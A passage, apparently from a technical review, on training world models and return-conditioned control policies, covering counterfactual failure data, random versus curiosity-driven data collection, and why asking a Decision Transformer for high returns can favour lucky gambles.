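In a shorter comparison, Xu and colleagues added either 140 altered demonstrations that failed or 140 ordinary failures by the robot's own control program. The gap between successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. Altered demonstrations show different actions after the same beginning, which should make the action harder to ignore. But the test sequences also came from altered demonstrations with the same kinds of mistake, so the comparison favoured CureWM.

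Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. In one simulated kitchen, training on altered grasps reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 of 30 attempts. On LIBERO-Goal, the main set of test tasks, the model also predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%.

*SAFER* (2026) collects driving mistakes from partly trained programs, and sometimes makes an expert program brake when it would have driven on, or drive on when it would have braked. It also records what the expert would have done in each situation, much as in counterfactual teaching. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to a robot model's training data. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with simulators or real robots, and found that a model can still get the number of failures right and their causes wrong.

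### What random actions cost

If a coin toss decided whether to pull out at the junction, pulling out would no longer depend on what the driver saw. The recorded collision rate after pulling out would be 25%, the same as for software that always pulled out. But that would mean about 250 collisions for every thousand times a car pulled out, compared with 11 for ordinary drivers, so researchers collect random driving data in simulators. These data can be used to learn what happens when a car pulls out in front of another, but not how often hedges hide oncoming cars on real roads.

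Actions break the link with u, even if they are far from random, as long as whoever chooses them uses only information that the model also receives. For example, a robot that acts only on the camera images given to its world model cannot respond to anything hidden from that model. Retraining on a model's own actions works for the same reason.

Completely random actions also rarely lead anywhere interesting. With three options at each step, a particular ten-step sequence occurs on average once in 59,049 attempts. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) compared several ways of collecting data for ten simulated tasks that their world model had never seen. They fine-tuned the model on 50 recordings per task from each source, then used it to plan actions. They also swapped actions between examples and divided the model's prediction error by its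 error with the original actions. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did not use the action.

| Source of new data | Error ratio with swapped actions | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert programs | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 2.34 | 0.390 |

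Random actions made the model more responsive, but its planning score was lower than with no new data. The "curiosity" method chose actions where the model's predictions seemed unreliable and, without an expert, did much better than random actions. *OnlineWM* (2026) similarly looks for informative actions in a simulator. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little.

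Varied data also have to resemble the behaviour the model will later simulate. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on a robot's unsupervised play and used it to predict the success rates of different control programs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. Training on human play, which did well in Hansen and Wang's experiment, gave the worst results here and often led to blurry videos. The paper suggests that human play differed too much from the programs' behaviour.

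### Asking for a high return

Some control models, such as the well-known Decision Transformer, take the desired result as the condition and generate actions to go with it. The result is usually a return, the total reward in a game or task. These models can also generate bad actions, but for a different reason.

Suppose a safe option always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model is trained on records of players who chose between the two by coin toss. When asked for a return of 10, the model will always gamble, because every player who received 10 had gambled. It will earn 1 on average instead of 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a similar example in which such models fail even with infinite data.

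A coin toss decided the action, so there is no confounder here and further randomisation would not help. The return is a common effect of the action and luck. Selecting the cases with a return of 10 selects the lucky gambles, but a player who repeats the gamble cannot control its outcome.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides a return into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. In the example, the average return over both options is 3. Choosing the gamble lowers the expected return by 2, and winning it adds 9, for a return of 10. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also separates what an agent controls from the randomness of its environment.

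When outcomes involve no chance, the problem largely disappears. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is promising in such settings if the recorded behaviour is good. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that it can also work when outcomes do involve chance, if the condition matches the real objective. The improvement can be small, however. If two equally common actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a model asked for success chooses the better one 55% of the time, up from 50% in the recorded data.

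If the players had known which gambles would pay, and this knowledge was hidden from the model, asking for a high return would also create a delusion. The model would predict favourable circumstances, even though the user's request has no effect on them. Ortega and colleagues therefore count the choice of a goal as an action too.

The players' later decisions can mislead a model as well. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model asked to win will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though after a diamond it would always pick the two more diamonds it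 needs to win.

Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this gradually. The odds of starting with a diamond double each time, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal strategy in any game with a fixed number of rounds and finitely many situations and actions, if the model initially gives every action a nonzero probability. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, retraining twice raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 for a model that moved first, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.
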